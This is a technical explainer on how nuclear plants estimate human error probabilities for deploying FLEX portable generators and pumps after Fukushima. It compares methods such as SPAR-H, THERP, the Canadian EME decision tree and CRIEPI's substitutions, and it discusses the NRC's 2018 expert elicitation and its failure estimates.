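EPRI called SPAR-H "potentially flexible enough" for many FLEX actions but did not regard it as a long-term option. The NRC developed SPAR-H to help grade how serious inspection findings are. The method does not meet Capability Category II, the middle of three levels of detail in the US industry's standard for risk assessments. More adaptable methods exist, such as ATHEANA, which can also handle harmful deliberate acts. EPRI left them out of its assessment because they depend heavily on expert judgment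 and take a lot of a plant's time.

### Days of work and several teams

An error probability usually describes one action within one period, but portable equipment needs attention for as long as it runs. EPRI could not say whether refuelling needs its own error probability or whether a crew that managed to start a pump can be assumed to keep it fuelled. An empty tank does not always mean failure. If the pump has run for hours, the reactor may be full of water and producing much less heat, which leaves the crew time to refuel and restart. Crews may also have to watch the water level for a day, and an analysis that covers only starting the pump may miss errors they make later, especially with unreliable instruments.

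People also tire. SPAR-H's fitness-for-duty factor multiplies the error probability by 5 when fitness is degraded, but the analyst has to decide when a crew without relief reaches that point. In 2014, EPRI knew of no standard way to assess the effects of lost sleep or shortages of food and water.

Coordination can fail even when every team does its own job well. In EPRI's example of a plant preparing for a flood, the people plugging drains must finish in time to help install the flood gates. If a manager starts the plugging too late, the gates will also be late. The methods EPRI examined provide no probability for choosing the wrong order of tasks.

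They can also give too much credit for help. In the Cause-Based Decision Tree, the analyst may lower certain failure probabilities once the technical support center has had time to assemble, however busy its staff are. In an accident at several reactors, as at Fukushima, the center might be too overloaded to give the advice the analyst assumed. EPRI suggests giving the center no credit in such cases.

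Some of the relevant errors happen long before the accident. For example, someone may borrow the towing vehicle for another job and leave it elsewhere, and THERP has no rate for that. Others are errors of commission, like the pump shutdown at Fukushima's Unit 3. Staff could also disable one portable pump, which appeared to be designed in a way that allowed this, by opening a pressurised water supply before starting the engine. The methods in EPRI's usual approach, including THERP and the Cause-Based Decision Tree, cannot estimate the probability of such an error.

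Not every FLEX action has all these difficulties. *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA* (Presley, 2017), an EPRI presentation at a public meeting with the NRC, describes actions ranging from simple to complex. In the simplest, crews follow good procedures to use equipment already in place, on a site with little damage. In the most complex, several groups work from judgment after core damage, and command has moved out of the control room. Presley considered adapted versions of existing methods adequate for many needs and called for new research on the harder cases.

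Presley lists many of the same gaps for external floods and for fires or other events that force a crew to abandon the control room. FLEX exposed these gaps on a large scale, but they arise wherever people work outside the control room. In some cases the nuclear industry does not yet understand how people can fail at the work, and one of her questions for a planned workshop was how they can fail to build a sandbag wall.

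### Why zero credit and control-room error rates both mislead

Xing and colleagues write that procedures can outline these actions only in general terms, and that current methods such as SPAR-H assume such actions are not feasible. Under that assumption, the error probability is 1 and the analysis gives no credit for the equipment.

This seems inconsistent with the calculation above, in which SPAR-H gave 0.375 for connecting a generator with poor procedures. Only two ratings on the SPAR-H worksheet set the probability to 1, inadequate time and a crew unfit for duty. Having no procedure multiplies the base probability by 50. The assumption therefore seems to come from how analysts limited their use of SPAR-H rather than from its arithmetic. They may have had good reason to be cautious because little data supported the numbers, but that doesn't show that the actions were impossible.

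Direct evidence also showed that crews could do the work. By 2018, according to Xing and colleagues, plants had written procedures for the strategies, and audits and validation had followed. If staff have towed the generator, connected it and finished within the time available, a blanket failure probability of 1 is wrong for those conditions.

Validation shows that an action is possible, not that it is reliable. Even ten successes in ten independent trials would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure probability as high as 0.31. Plants also cannot rehearse everything. EPRI gives the example of connecting a portable control board to the cables of the reactor's relief valves, which nobody would want to do in most plant conditions. The timing for off-site equipment may rest on little more than a general assumption that 24 hours is enough. The NRC's expert panel also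 worried about the loosely defined training intervals and noted that some of the people who would do the work might have had no hands-on practice.

In the invented blackout example from the beginning, with generator breakdowns included, the choice of error probability makes this difference:

| Assumption about the crew | Error probability | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Action not feasible | 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
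| SPAR-H example | 0.375 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SPAR-H base rate without adjustment | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Giving these actions zero credit makes a plant whose crews practise every few months look the same as one where nobody has started the generator since delivery. Better training or a clearer procedure would not change the result, so the model gives the owner no reason to pay for either. Zero credit also exaggerates the share of total risk that comes from blackouts, which could divert money and attention from other accidents, so it is not necessarily the safe choice.

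Using the unadjusted base rate has the opposite effect. With an error probability of 0.001, nearly all the remaining risk comes from generator breakdowns, so the owner would see value in maintenance but not in practice. That conclusion would depend on assuming that a crew working in the dark, with a thin procedure and little training, is as reliable as operators performing a familiar action under normal conditions.

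Even if everyone accepts a moderate error probability for the generator, a plant can still lose credit for it because of a limit on combined probabilities. NRC guidance suggests a minimum of 10⁻⁵ for the combined probability of failing a series of human actions, because analysts distrust smaller values. Crews usually turn to portable equipment after several other attempts have failed. If the combined probability of those failures is already 10⁻⁵, adding a generator with an error probability of 0.1 should reduce it to 10⁻⁶, but the limit keeps it at 10⁻⁵. In 2014, EPRI described the use of such a limit as an open question for the industry.

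Most of the plant models that EPRI surveyed that year used screening values for FLEX actions because the plants had not yet written detailed procedures. Screening values are rough probabilities used to check whether an action affects total risk enough to need closer study. The methods available to the few plants that had attempted a detailed analysis covered only part of what they needed to analyze.

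## How did the nuclear industry adapt the existing methods?

Plants that wanted credit for portable equipment needed error probabilities for using it before anyone had built a method to estimate them. For most of the decade after Fukushima, analysts used existing methods, usually the Cause-Based Decision Tree for the decision and THERP for the hands-on work. They filled the gaps with screening values, multipliers for bad conditions, and error rates from tasks they considered similar enough.

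### EPRI's damage states

EPRI published an early adaptation, mainly for earthquakes, in December 2012. *Advancing Human Reliability Analysis Methods for External Events* (Julius, Grobbelaar and Kohlhepp, 2014) describes the method. The analyst first assigns the plant to one of four damage states, from no damage to safety equipment up to widespread damage to critical instruments. If the action is feasible and already in the plant's risk model, the analyst usually multiplies its existing error probability by a factor between 2 and 50. The factor depends on the damage state, the location, the spare time, whether the crew has memorized the action, and whether the signal to act comes before or after staff have toured the plant to check for damage. That tour usually happens within four to eight hours of an earthquake.

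The multipliers would raise an ordinary error probability of 0.002 to between 0.004 and 0.1. New actions, such as connecting a FLEX generator, have no ordinary error probability, so the analyst applies the same multipliers to a base value. The screening result for these actions may not go below 0.01.

Spare time matters here because earthquakes seem to delay operators more often than they make them fail. The damage states are cruder. EPRI lists both Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini among its examples of the worst state, although Daini kept more of its power and avoided core damage.

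If the screening value makes an action look important, the analyst does a detailed calculation with the usual methods. When the plant is very badly damaged, the analyst replaces any result below a minimum value with that minimum, because the uncertainty about the damage outweighs everything else. For actions in external floods, Julius and colleagues concede that it can be hard to tell whether the resulting probability is conservative or realistic.

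### A decision tree for Canadian plants

Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power funded a method specifically for portable equipment. *Simplified Human Reliability Analysis Process for Emergency Mitigation Equipment (EME) Deployment* (MacLeod, Parry and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, which covers only retrieving, transporting and installing the equipment. The analyst uses other methods to estimate the probability of error in deciding to deploy the equipment and in operating it later.

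Every calculation starts from a failure probability of 0.1, which is a screening value from the NRC's guidance on good practice rather than a measured failure rate. It assumes step-by-step installation instructions, trained staff and at least one team member who has practised the job. It is also used as an average over heat, cold, snow and darkness, except where the weather is the hazard under study.

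For high winds, the analyst adjusts the base value as follows.

| Condition | Adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The team must work during the storm | × 2 for stress | THERP, for skilled staff following written steps |
| The wind is below the plant's safety limit for outdoor work | × 2 for physical difficulty | Judgment |
| The wind is above that limit | Probability set to 1 | Safety rule |
| The team has time to check and redo its own installation | × 0.5 | THERP's formula for high dependency |
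| A qualified person from outside the team also has time to check it | × 0.1 | THERP, for routine checks in normal conditions |

Multiplying these factors gives 0.1 for a team that works after the storm with no time for checks, 0.05 with a self-check, and 0.005 with both checks. During the storm, each figure is four times as high.

The spare time decides which checks count:

time margin = 100 × (time available − time required) / installation time

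The time available runs from when the team can start to when the plant needs the equipment. The time required covers transport, installation and starting the flow of water or power. A self-check needs a margin of at least 100 per cent, and an outside check needs 200 per cent. Fallen branches and similar obstacles double the time for each affected part of the job.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the team has 180 minutes and needs 30 to transport the equipment, 40 to install it and 10 to start it. The margin is 100 × (180 − 80) / 40 = 250 per cent, and the error probability after the storm is 0.005. If branches on the road double the transport time, the margin falls past a threshold to 175 per cent and the probability rises tenfold to 0.05. If they also double the installation time, the margin is 38 per cent and the probability is 0.1. Real crews don't become ten times less reliable at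 the threshold, so an analyst should vary the times before relying on the result.

The factor for the outside check is the most generous in the tree. It comes from routine work in an undamaged plant, and MacLeod and colleagues rely on the storm multipliers to make up for that. But if the storm makes the installers four times more likely to err, it may also make the checker more likely to miss the error, and the calculation applies the fourfold increase only once.

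Before using the tree, the analyst has to show that the job is feasible. The plant gets no credit if any part of the work is in a flooded area or close to a fire. The method assumes that high radiation does not affect the deployment, so it could not have covered much of the work at Daiichi. It considers fatigue only at this stage, which treats a crew as either fit or unfit. At a site with several reactors, the analyst assumes that the one under study is the last to receive its equipment, which is cautious for every reactor except the one that is actually last. In 2014 only the two Canadian companies had used the method, and its developers warned of "considerable uncertainty" in the numbers.

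### NEI 16-06 and the regulator's objections

In a 2015 white paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, proposed a similar starting point, with a base human error probability of 0.1 and a base probability of 0.1 that each train of equipment is unavailable or fails. In the hypothetical blackout example from the beginning, these values would give a 0.19 chance that no power arrives and cut the core damage frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

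NRC staff (2015) replied that the human reliability and data parts did not seem adequately justified, even for limited uses. Some of the licence changes the industry was considering would need rigorous review of the plant's models for internal and external events. In further comments on NEI's proposals, NRC staff wrote that plants could not substitute qualitative insights for numbers, and that equipment stored off-site should be out of scope. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2016) lists a workshop on the staff's comments for 16 March 2016.

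NEI issued its guidance, NEI 16-06, later that year. The guidance uses the Cause-Based Decision Tree and THERP to analyse FLEX actions, according to *Modeling FLEX Human Actions Using the EMRALD Dynamic Risk Assessment Tool* (Park, Ulrich and colleagues, 2021). The staff comments above concern NEI's drafts. The NRC assessed the finished guidance separately in 2017 and updated that assessment in 2022.

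Combining the two methods does not produce the rates that EPRI had found missing from THERP, such as those for towing a pump or connecting a hose. The analyst still has to borrow a rate from another task and defend the choice. In 2018 EPRI published guidance with worked examples to make these choices more consistent. The plans that Presley presented the year before included three kinds of example:

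- deploying and starting a pump under hazards of different severity
- declaring an ELAP and shedding load with procedures that leave more or less to judgment
- refuelling, and using equipment already in position.

A fourth example, building a sandbag wall after a dam break, was to include no numbers. Presley also put the justification of borrowed THERP values on the agenda for the workshop on the examples. Where further research could settle a question, analysts would use agreed values in the meantime. Agreed values stop plants from getting different answers for the same job, but those answers can all be wrong by the same amount.

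### What EDF Energy would and would not claim

EDF Energy, which runs nuclear power stations in Britain, bought its own portable equipment after Fukushima and stored most of it away from the stations. Reid (2018) explains in *Human Reliability Assessment for ‘Flex’ Equipment* that the company makes no formal claim for this equipment against an unknown hazard because a large enough disaster would stop even its very capable transport vehicles, and nobody can say how likely that is without specifying the disaster's size. EDF Energy had tried analysing storms and floods worse than its 1-in-10,000-year predictions, but Reid calls the exercise fruitless because there was always a worse event to consider.

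For a defined hazard, the company first asks whether the task is feasible. Analysts break it into steps and watch staff do it or walk through it with them, then build a timeline that includes finding and fixing a likely mistake. For a task that involves joining many hoses, the timeline allows for one bad joint and the walk along the line to find it. It also allows more time for poor conditions, such as twice as long to lay hose over rubble. The company does not claim that staff can wade through floodwater, since they may not see holes or obstructions. It may claim that they can carry out a very simple outdoor action in winds up to force 11, but Reid could not say at what wind speed a complex deployment stops being feasible.

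The analysts estimate a probability only after this, usually with NARA (Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment). They match each part of the task to one of 13 generic types and adjust its base error probability for the conditions. They can use the result to support a rounded-up figure. At one station, EDF Energy claims a failure probability of 0.1 per demand for an emergency petrol-driven pump that feeds the boilers. This modest claim is enough because the station would need the pump so rarely.

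Showing that a task is feasible does not by itself justify a failure probability such as 0.1, although Reid calls that step straightforward. A crew that fails three times in ten can still complete a demonstration, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1 would take 29 successes in 29 independent trials. Reid's argument is stronger where the timeline has room for several mistakes, because most errors with hoses and pumps are visible and delay the job rather than make it fail.

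Reid compares this approach with the Canadian tree and finds it similar but more flexible. The analyst can consider factors beyond a small fixed set, but this freedom makes it harder for two analysts to reach the same number. EDF Energy preferred not to depend on people where it could avoid doing so. When a new study showed that one site might flood, the company used warnings, early shutdown and staff preparation as temporary measures and then built a flood wall.

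### A portable pump, step by step

Researchers at Japan's Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry (CRIEPI) published the most detailed set of substitutions. *Models and Knowhow for Human Reliability Analysis on Portable Equipment* (Nonose, Kirimoto et al., 2022) works through a job at a hypothetical plant, where a crew uses a pump truck and hoses to refill a pit with seawater. The table lists the substitute for each part of the job, with a judgment of how well it matches.

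| Part of the job | What stands in for it | Error probability | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to use the pump | Cause-Based Decision Tree, with the emergency centre in place of the control room | Depends on the answers | Fair, if the centre has good information and enough time |
| Pass on the order by phone or radio | THERP's rates for leaving out or miswriting an item in a written procedure | 0.00484 for each error | Poor, because a writer can reread the page |
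| Drive to the site | Nothing | 0 | Good only if the roads are open |
| Lay and connect hoses | A rate for choosing the wrong port, if there are several | 0 for bends and loose joints | Good where leaks are harmless and easy to see |
| Set a four-way valve | THERP's rates for valves worked by hand | Depends on the type of valve | Close |
| Start the engine with one button | Nothing | 0 | Good, though it does not cover an engine that won't start |
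| Handle the fuel nozzle | Nothing | 0 | Good, though it does not cover arriving too late |

CRIEPI's analysts assign a step an error probability of zero if failure is hard to imagine, if skilled staff do the step automatically, or if a failure would be obvious at once and block the next step. For example, a crew that has not removed the cap from a hose port will notice because it cannot attach the hose. The analysis still counts the time these steps take, so it treats a problem on the road as a delay.

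Analysts in the United States had faced the same lack of data on hauling equipment and handling hoses, and some had given the equipment no credit. CRIEPI's example gives it almost full credit. To support this, the example cites site surveys that found, for instance, improved roads, but these surveys are hypothetical, and a real plant has to do its own. At Daiichi, a displaced tank and a locked gate blocked the fire engine, and later a working engine ran out of fuel. In both cases, an analyst could justify a zero probability of error for driving and for handling the nozzle and still miss the failure, unless the timeline included the gate and the radiation that kept people away from the engine.

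Nonose and colleagues fill a gap in THERP by assigning error probabilities to messages sent by telephone and radio. THERP gives spoken orders an error probability of zero because it assumes that people who talk face to face will correct misunderstandings, and Nonose and colleagues keep that assumption for conversations in the same room. For remote messages, the two rates in the table add up to a probability of about 0.01 that a message is incomplete or wrong. If sender and receiver both follow the same procedure, the chance of missing the error is 0.0038, which would reduce the total to about 0.00004 if the two failures were independent. That is very low for a noisy site with several teams on one channel. Nonose and colleagues tell analysts to allow for dependency and stress. They use parts of IDHEAS, a newer NRC method, to estimate separately the chances of mishearing a message and of forgetting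 to send it. They also allow an error probability of zero for simple messages, such as a report that work is complete, when someone would soon notice the mistake.

Crediting several checks in a row can make any estimated error probability tiny, so CRIEPI normally counts no more than two checks per step. It suggests a minimum error probability of 10⁻⁵ for a step that only the worker checks, and 10⁻⁶ if a colleague checks it too. These limits apply to single steps, so they cannot be compared directly with the Canadian result of 0.005 for a whole deployment, but they show that Japanese analysts can give much more credit for checking.

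### Refuelling again and again

A pump that runs for days needs fuel many times. If one refuelling has an error probability of 0.03, simply adding up 40 of them gives 1.2, which is impossible. CRIEPI's solution is to assume that crews learn. In its example, a refuelling has three steps with error probabilities E₁, E₂ and E₃. The first time, the total is E₁ + E₂ + E₃. From the second time on, THERP's dependency equations shrink the last two terms:

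total = E₁ + k × (E₂ + E₃), with k = 19/20, 6/7, 1/2 and finally 0.

If each step has a probability of 0.01, the total falls from 0.03 for the first refuelling to 0.01 for the fifth. Over five refuellings the sum is 0.116 instead of 0.15.

The total exceeds 1 because it adds the 0.03 chance of error for each of the 40 refuellings. If the refuellings are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰ = 0.70, which is still high. Learning may well reduce it, but Nonose and colleagues chose the five stages for convenience and give no measurements of how fast crews improve. They also leave out fatigue, which would raise the probability again on the second or third day.

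### How people and equipment share the total

Adapted methods mostly estimate the chance that crews will do something wrong. Park and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, instead simulated how often crews would finish too late. Their model of an extended loss of power included three human actions with error probabilities of 0.05 to 0.06, calculated with SPAR-H. The average time required was shorter than the time available for each action; the generator took 195 of the 240 minutes available.

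The FLEX strategy nevertheless failed in about 70 per cent of 100,000 runs. Crews ran out of time in 57,461 runs and made another kind of error in 12,305. Equipment failure caused only 389 of the failures. For lack of data, Park and colleagues assumed that the times varied with a standard deviation of half their average. A narrower spread would have produced far fewer late finishes, so these proportions are not a forecast for any plant. But the simulation shows that comparing averages is a poor test of feasibility.

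Its equipment failure rates also look optimistic compared with later records. Linthicum and Powell's *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data* reports results from 99 US plants, collected up to about 2019.

| Equipment | Fails to start | Fails during 24 hours of running |
|---|---|---|
| Portable diesel generator | 0.0435 | 0.247 |
| Portable diesel-driven pump | 0.0338 | 0.372 |

Park and colleagues used probabilities of about 0.003 for a generator failing to start and 0.035 for one failing to run. With the figures from the plants, a single generator has a 0.28 chance of failing even if the crew makes no errors. A crew error probability of 0.1 raises the chance of having no power to 0.35. Cutting it to 0.01 only lowers the total to 0.29, so the owner would gain more from a second generator or better maintenance.

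The failure rates for running equipment may be too high. Plants rarely run this equipment for more than an hour, so the estimate for a whole day depends mostly on a few early breakdowns over very few operating hours. Linthicum and Powell expect the rates to fall as plants fix early faults. The data also include some dead batteries as equipment failures, even though staff could have replaced or recharged them within 15 minutes. An analyst could treat that repair as a human action. The owners' group for pressurised water reactors revised its report on the data in September 2021 to address findings from an NRC audit.

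### Recent changes to dependency

The same owners' group brought operators and risk analysts together in June 2021 to look for excessive caution in the usual methods. LaBarge, Ritter and Dolan (2022) report in *Benefits and Lessons Learned from PRA / Operations Interface at Nuclear Power Plants* that the operators disagreed with several branches of the Cause-Based Decision Tree. For example, they did not think they were more likely to misread a gauge on a back panel than one in front of them. They also considered most steps in modern emergency procedures clear, though new procedures that crews had rarely used might still be ambiguous. FLEX guidelines are more likely to be ambiguous than the emergency procedures the operators knew best.

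The operators' main complaint was that THERP's formulas overstated dependency for a modern control room. Crews often do many things correctly between two errors, and their procedures give them chances to restart the diagnosis. The operators' view is informed, but they were judging their own profession at a meeting meant to find conservatism. It also provides little evidence about crews outdoors who share one vehicle and one radio channel.

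EPRI has since published a new way to treat dependency, with a first version in 2024 and the full technical report in 2025 (Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues, 2026, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology*). The analyst looks for a specific mechanism that could make several actions fail together, such as one false belief about the state of the plant, and estimates the probability that it makes them all fail. Reviewers have suggested more testing and guidance for earthquakes and other external hazards where analysts use multipliers to derive error probabilities, as in EPRI's 2012 approach.

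## What failure probabilities did experts give for FLEX actions?

In 2018 the NRC asked six experts to estimate error probabilities for FLEX actions directly. On average, the experts thought that the strategy as a whole would fail in about half of real events. The NRC wanted benchmarks for IDHEAS-ECA, a new HRA method it was developing, and a basis for reviewing plants' claims of credit. It did not wait for data because, as Xing and colleagues explain, plants trained on FLEX only every few years and nobody had a system for recording how well crews did. Kichline, Xing and colleagues (2018) described the project at a conference that September in *Use of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis of Implementing FLEX*, and the NRC published the full results in December 2020.

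### How the panel worked

Nobody had yet used FLEX strategies in a real emergency when the NRC turned to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from a panel. Three members came from the NRC: two senior analysts and an engineer who had been on site for 50 audits of plants' strategies. The three industry members were a serving senior reactor operator, a former one, and a consultant who had helped NRC staff review FLEX plans.

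The panel held five teleconferences and one face-to-face workshop. Each expert made initial estimates before the workshop, defended them there when the others asked questions, and revised them afterwards. The organisers asked for a range of views and did not press for agreement. They then averaged the six answers with equal weight.

The experts also received data on similar work elsewhere. Maintenance records from German nuclear plants gave an error rate of 1 in 490 for operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, and 1 in 33 for connecting a cable between test equipment and a control cabinet. In a study of lifeboat evacuation, one step had a failure probability of 0.007 in controlled conditions and 0.036 in severe ones. Some of this data was itself expert judgment, including an estimate of 0.3 for unknown emergencies on railways.

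For each task, the experts gave the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles of the error probability. The 50th percentile is the central estimate, which the expert thinks the true probability is equally likely to be above or below. The 1st and 99th percentiles represent the best and worst cases the expert considers possible.

### Two scenarios, and what they assumed away

One scenario has no external hazard. Offsite power fails while one of the plant's two diesel generators is disassembled for maintenance. With the second diesel still running, the plant decides to bring out the portable generator as a precaution. The plant also needs the portable pump because of a blocked water intake or similar failure. Later the second diesel fails, and the crew has to decide whether to declare an ELAP.

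In the other scenario, a flood cuts offsite power and disables both diesel generators. It is dark, cold and windy. Debris blocks some routes, and water stands one to three feet deep in some places where people must walk or work. Nobody will relieve the staff for 8 to 12 hours.

Both scenarios concern a plant with a single reactor and batteries that last four hours. The generator and pump are in a building outside the security fence. The panel also made three assumptions that favour the crew:

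- There is enough time for every action.
- Fatigue has no effect on performance.
- Staffing is minimal but sufficient, although nobody is available to check a colleague's work.

Because of the assumption about time, the panel's estimates leave out a large part of the problem. They cover only the chance that people make an error. IDHEAS, the framework behind the new method, treats the chance that people run out of time separately, and an analyst has to add it for each plant. NRC audits had checked that plants' plans left enough time, but Xing and colleagues acknowledge that both the time available and the time needed can differ in a real event. In the Idaho simulation, most failures came from crews running out of time.

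Fatigue was left out because it is hard to assess, although Xing and colleagues expect that real crews would be very tired, short of sleep and worried about their families. Some experts did not keep strictly to the staffing assumption and justified high estimates by how many field operators would be busy with other duties. One expert also raised estimates for the sunny day because of cold, wind and water on the site. The scenario description made this confusion easy because it included a wind strong enough to push debris against the water intake.

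### The estimates

The table gives the panel's averages for each task.

| Task | No hazard: 1st | 50th | 99th | Flood: 1st | 50th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to use generator | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Transport generator | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.27 | 0.038 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Connect and start generator | 0.027 | 0.088 | 0.31 | 0.043 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Operate generator | 0.024 | 0.052 | 0.22 | 0.036 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
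| Decide to use pump | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Transport pump | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.33 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Connect pump | 0.019 | 0.078 | 0.27 | 0.036 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Start and operate pump | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.21 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Decide to use another water source | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.11 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.091 |
| Refill water tank | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.28 | 0.072 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
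| Declare ELAP | 0.046 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.089 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Deep load shed | 0.011 | 0.063 | 0.22 | 0.025 | 0.080 | 0.31 |

In the flood, the decisions to use the generator and pump have no separate estimates because they follow from declaring an ELAP.

Xing and colleagues put these values at about ten times those for well-practised emergency actions in a control room. The flood roughly doubles or triples most of the estimates for hands-on work. One panel member had asked operators about bad weather at every plant he visited and summarised their answers as "if it is bad outside, it sucks". The panel thought that, in the worst case, crews would fail about half the time at just getting the generator into position.

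The Canadian decision tree starts from a failure probability of 0.1 for retrieving, transporting and installing portable equipment. Treating the panel's figures for transporting and connecting the generator as independent gives a combined probability of 0.14 on the calm day and 0.28 in the flood. These starting points are fairly close, but the final results can differ greatly because the Canadian method allows credit for checks that the panel assumed nobody would make.

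Deep load shed is the easiest estimate to compare with data. In both scenarios one person has to open 18 breakers in two locations, with no special labels and no warning if one is missed. If the German rate of 1 in 490 applied to each breaker independently, the probability of at least one error would be

1 − (489/490)¹⁸ = 0.036.

The panel's estimates of 0.063 and 0.080 are about twice that, which seems reasonable for rushed work by flashlight. The organisers compared the panel's estimates with two existing risk models, which used 0.1 and 0.12 for a similar action.

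The definition of failure may be too strict, however, because missing a single breaker counts as failing the whole task. One expert objected that opening 17 of the 18 breakers would still save much of the battery charge. At plants with more than 70 breakers to open, the same German error rate raises the chance of at least one error to 0.13, but each missed breaker usually matters less.

The panel gave no central estimate for two other actions: clearing debris after the flood, and restoring equipment if offsite power returned after a load shed. For both, it recommended treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Clearing debris depends on how much there is and on the available routes, tools and people. Restoring equipment is difficult because it may be unclear what is running or what will start by itself when power returns. Most members thought crews would rather continue with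 FLEX than turn back halfway.

### Why declaring an ELAP was harder on a calm day

Declaring an ELAP is the only task in the table with a lower central estimate in the flood than in the other scenario. In both scenarios, the crew should declare one if AC power has been out for an hour and they do not expect it back within four hours. The panel estimated the probability that the crew would not declare an ELAP within that first hour.

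On the calm day, the crew has good reasons to wait. Nothing outside suggests a disaster, maintenance staff may still be diagnosing the diesel, and the grid operator may not know when offsite power will return. The diesel could be running again soon if the problem is a valve out of place, but not if the crankshaft has broken. The experts thought a crew without this information would probably use the whole hour, hoping for news.

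The declaration also has drawbacks. It leads to a deep load shed, which starts with the largest loads, and some equipment may be ruined when its lubricating oil pumps stop. One expert assumed that cutting DC power would also make it harder to restart the diesel. The crew would give up permanent equipment they know well for portable equipment they rarely use, while the emergency procedures keep directing them to restore normal power. Their FLEX training is about extreme external events, so they may not think FLEX applies on a calm day.

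A flood removes some of this doubt, because someone can open a door and see why offsite power will probably stay off. The panel thought that having less information could make it easier to decide promptly, though not necessarily correctly. But during a flood, reports arrive through at least four channels, and people can easily misunderstand them. For example, "they are getting there in an hour" could mean that a repair will be finished in an hour or that the repair team will only have arrived by then.

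The experts compared the ELAP decision with others that crews are reluctant to make. They thought it was easier to decide to use feed and bleed, the cooling method that the Davis-Besse supervisor avoided, because that method now has clear criteria and crews have practiced it for years. The decision to leave the control room during a fire was more similar to the ELAP decision. After a fire at one plant, crews who knew the rules for leaving said they would stay until it became physically impossible.

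According to the panel's discussion, all crews declare an ELAP in time on the simulator. Some members also thought that a team makes up for one person's hesitation, and that experienced supervisors at the same plant would reach the same decision. These are serious objections to failure probabilities of 0.19 and 0.31. However, simulator exercises have to give trainees enough information to make the decision, so they leave out much of the uncertainty that makes crews hesitate.

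The estimate is best read as the chance of missing a deadline that protects the batteries. If power returns after 70 minutes, a crew that waited has failed by the panel's definition, even though it kept its normal equipment and avoided a load shed. The panel did not estimate how often crews would declare an ELAP unnecessarily, and a risk model that includes only late declarations will make early ones look free of risk.

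### What the estimates add up to

Xing and colleagues name four core actions: declaring an ELAP, shedding load, using the generator and using the pump. Failure of any one can defeat the strategy. They report a combined error probability of 0.55. When asked about the whole strategy, the experts gave a similar average of 0.51, with individual answers ranging from 0.3 to 0.6.

They do not state how they obtained 0.55. In the flood, the four actions consist of eight tasks, three each for the generator and the pump. Treating all eight as independent and using the central estimates gives

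1 − (0.86 × 0.84 × 0.88) × (0.88 × 0.87 × 0.86) × 0.81 × 0.92 = 0.69.

This is above the highest of the experts' direct estimates. Two other calculations come closer to the published figure. Applying the same formula to the corresponding tasks on the calm day gives 0.57. For the flood, averaging the three task estimates for the generator and for the pump, then adding the failure probabilities of the four actions, gives 0.54. Neither matches exactly, so the rule used to get the published figure remains unknown.

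The task failures are probably not independent. Dependency makes it more likely that several backups fail together, but it lowers the overall chance of failure in a chain where every task must succeed. If the same badly trained crews fail at both the generator and the pump, fewer events go wrong in total. In the extreme case, all the failures would occur in the same events as late ELAP declarations, and the total for the flood would be 0.19. Shared causes such as poor training therefore suggest a figure between 0.19 and 0.69.

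The calculation also leaves out several problems that could make failure more likely. Crews may run out of time, especially if a delay in one task leaves too little for the next. Equipment may break down, and debris may have to be cleared first. The panel spread its failure probability for debris removal evenly from 0 to 1. Using the average of 0.5 and treating the tasks as independent, adding debris removal raises the total failure probability for the flood from 0.69 to 0.84. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a crew notices a mistake and tries again, which would lower the total.

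The same six people gave both 0.55 and 0.51 after discussing the same scenarios, so the agreement shows that their answers were roughly consistent but is weak evidence for either number. Either one would roughly halve the core damage frequency in the invented blackout example.

### Training and other conditions

The panel gave training as one of its main reasons for high estimates. The scenarios assumed that staff trained on FLEX every two to four years, but the experts knew of proposals for intervals of six to eight years. They expected skill with large equipment to decline steeply after four years. At one plant, staff had taken half a day to start the pumps and might still have counted as adequately trained. Elsewhere, trained staff needed the manufacturer's help to start a gas turbine that had been installed for decades.

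FLEX was also outside the systematic approach to training, the nuclear industry's formal system for designing and checking training. Some panel members would have given FLEX actions no credit until plants included them in that system. Others said that including them would cut their failure probability estimates about tenfold.

Cutting all eight central estimates for the flood tenfold would reduce the total failure probability, assuming independent failures, from 0.69 to 0.10. But training probably would not help equally with every task. Practice should make connecting a cable much more reliable, but a supervisor deciding whether to declare an ELAP would still not know when the grid will recover. If the estimate for that declaration stayed at 0.19 and the others fell tenfold, the total would be 0.26. The tenfold reduction is itself an opinion, and the panel had no records comparing FLEX crews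 with different training.

Unfamiliarity was the other main reason. Crews had never used the strategies in a real event, and plants had often tested them with recently trained staff, who might perform better than whoever was on shift years later. The experts thought using the equipment in ordinary power failures would help, because staff would gain experience and find faults in equipment that otherwise sat unused.

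The NRC had hoped to learn how much each condition, such as poor lighting or vague procedures, changes an error probability. This largely failed, as only two experts offered any numbers, and those were limited. The panel argued that single conditions rarely vary alone in real work and that estimates of their effects should come from research. The discussion still produced some rough figures for particular changes.

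| Change | Suggested effect on the error probability |
|---|---|
| Both diesels have failed when the crew deploys the equipment on the calm day | 2 to 5 times higher |
| The crew must also refuel the pump | 2 to 4 times higher |
| The pump's connection points are outdoors and unprotected instead of indoors | About 10 times higher |
| Breakers have special reflective labels | 2 to 10 times lower |

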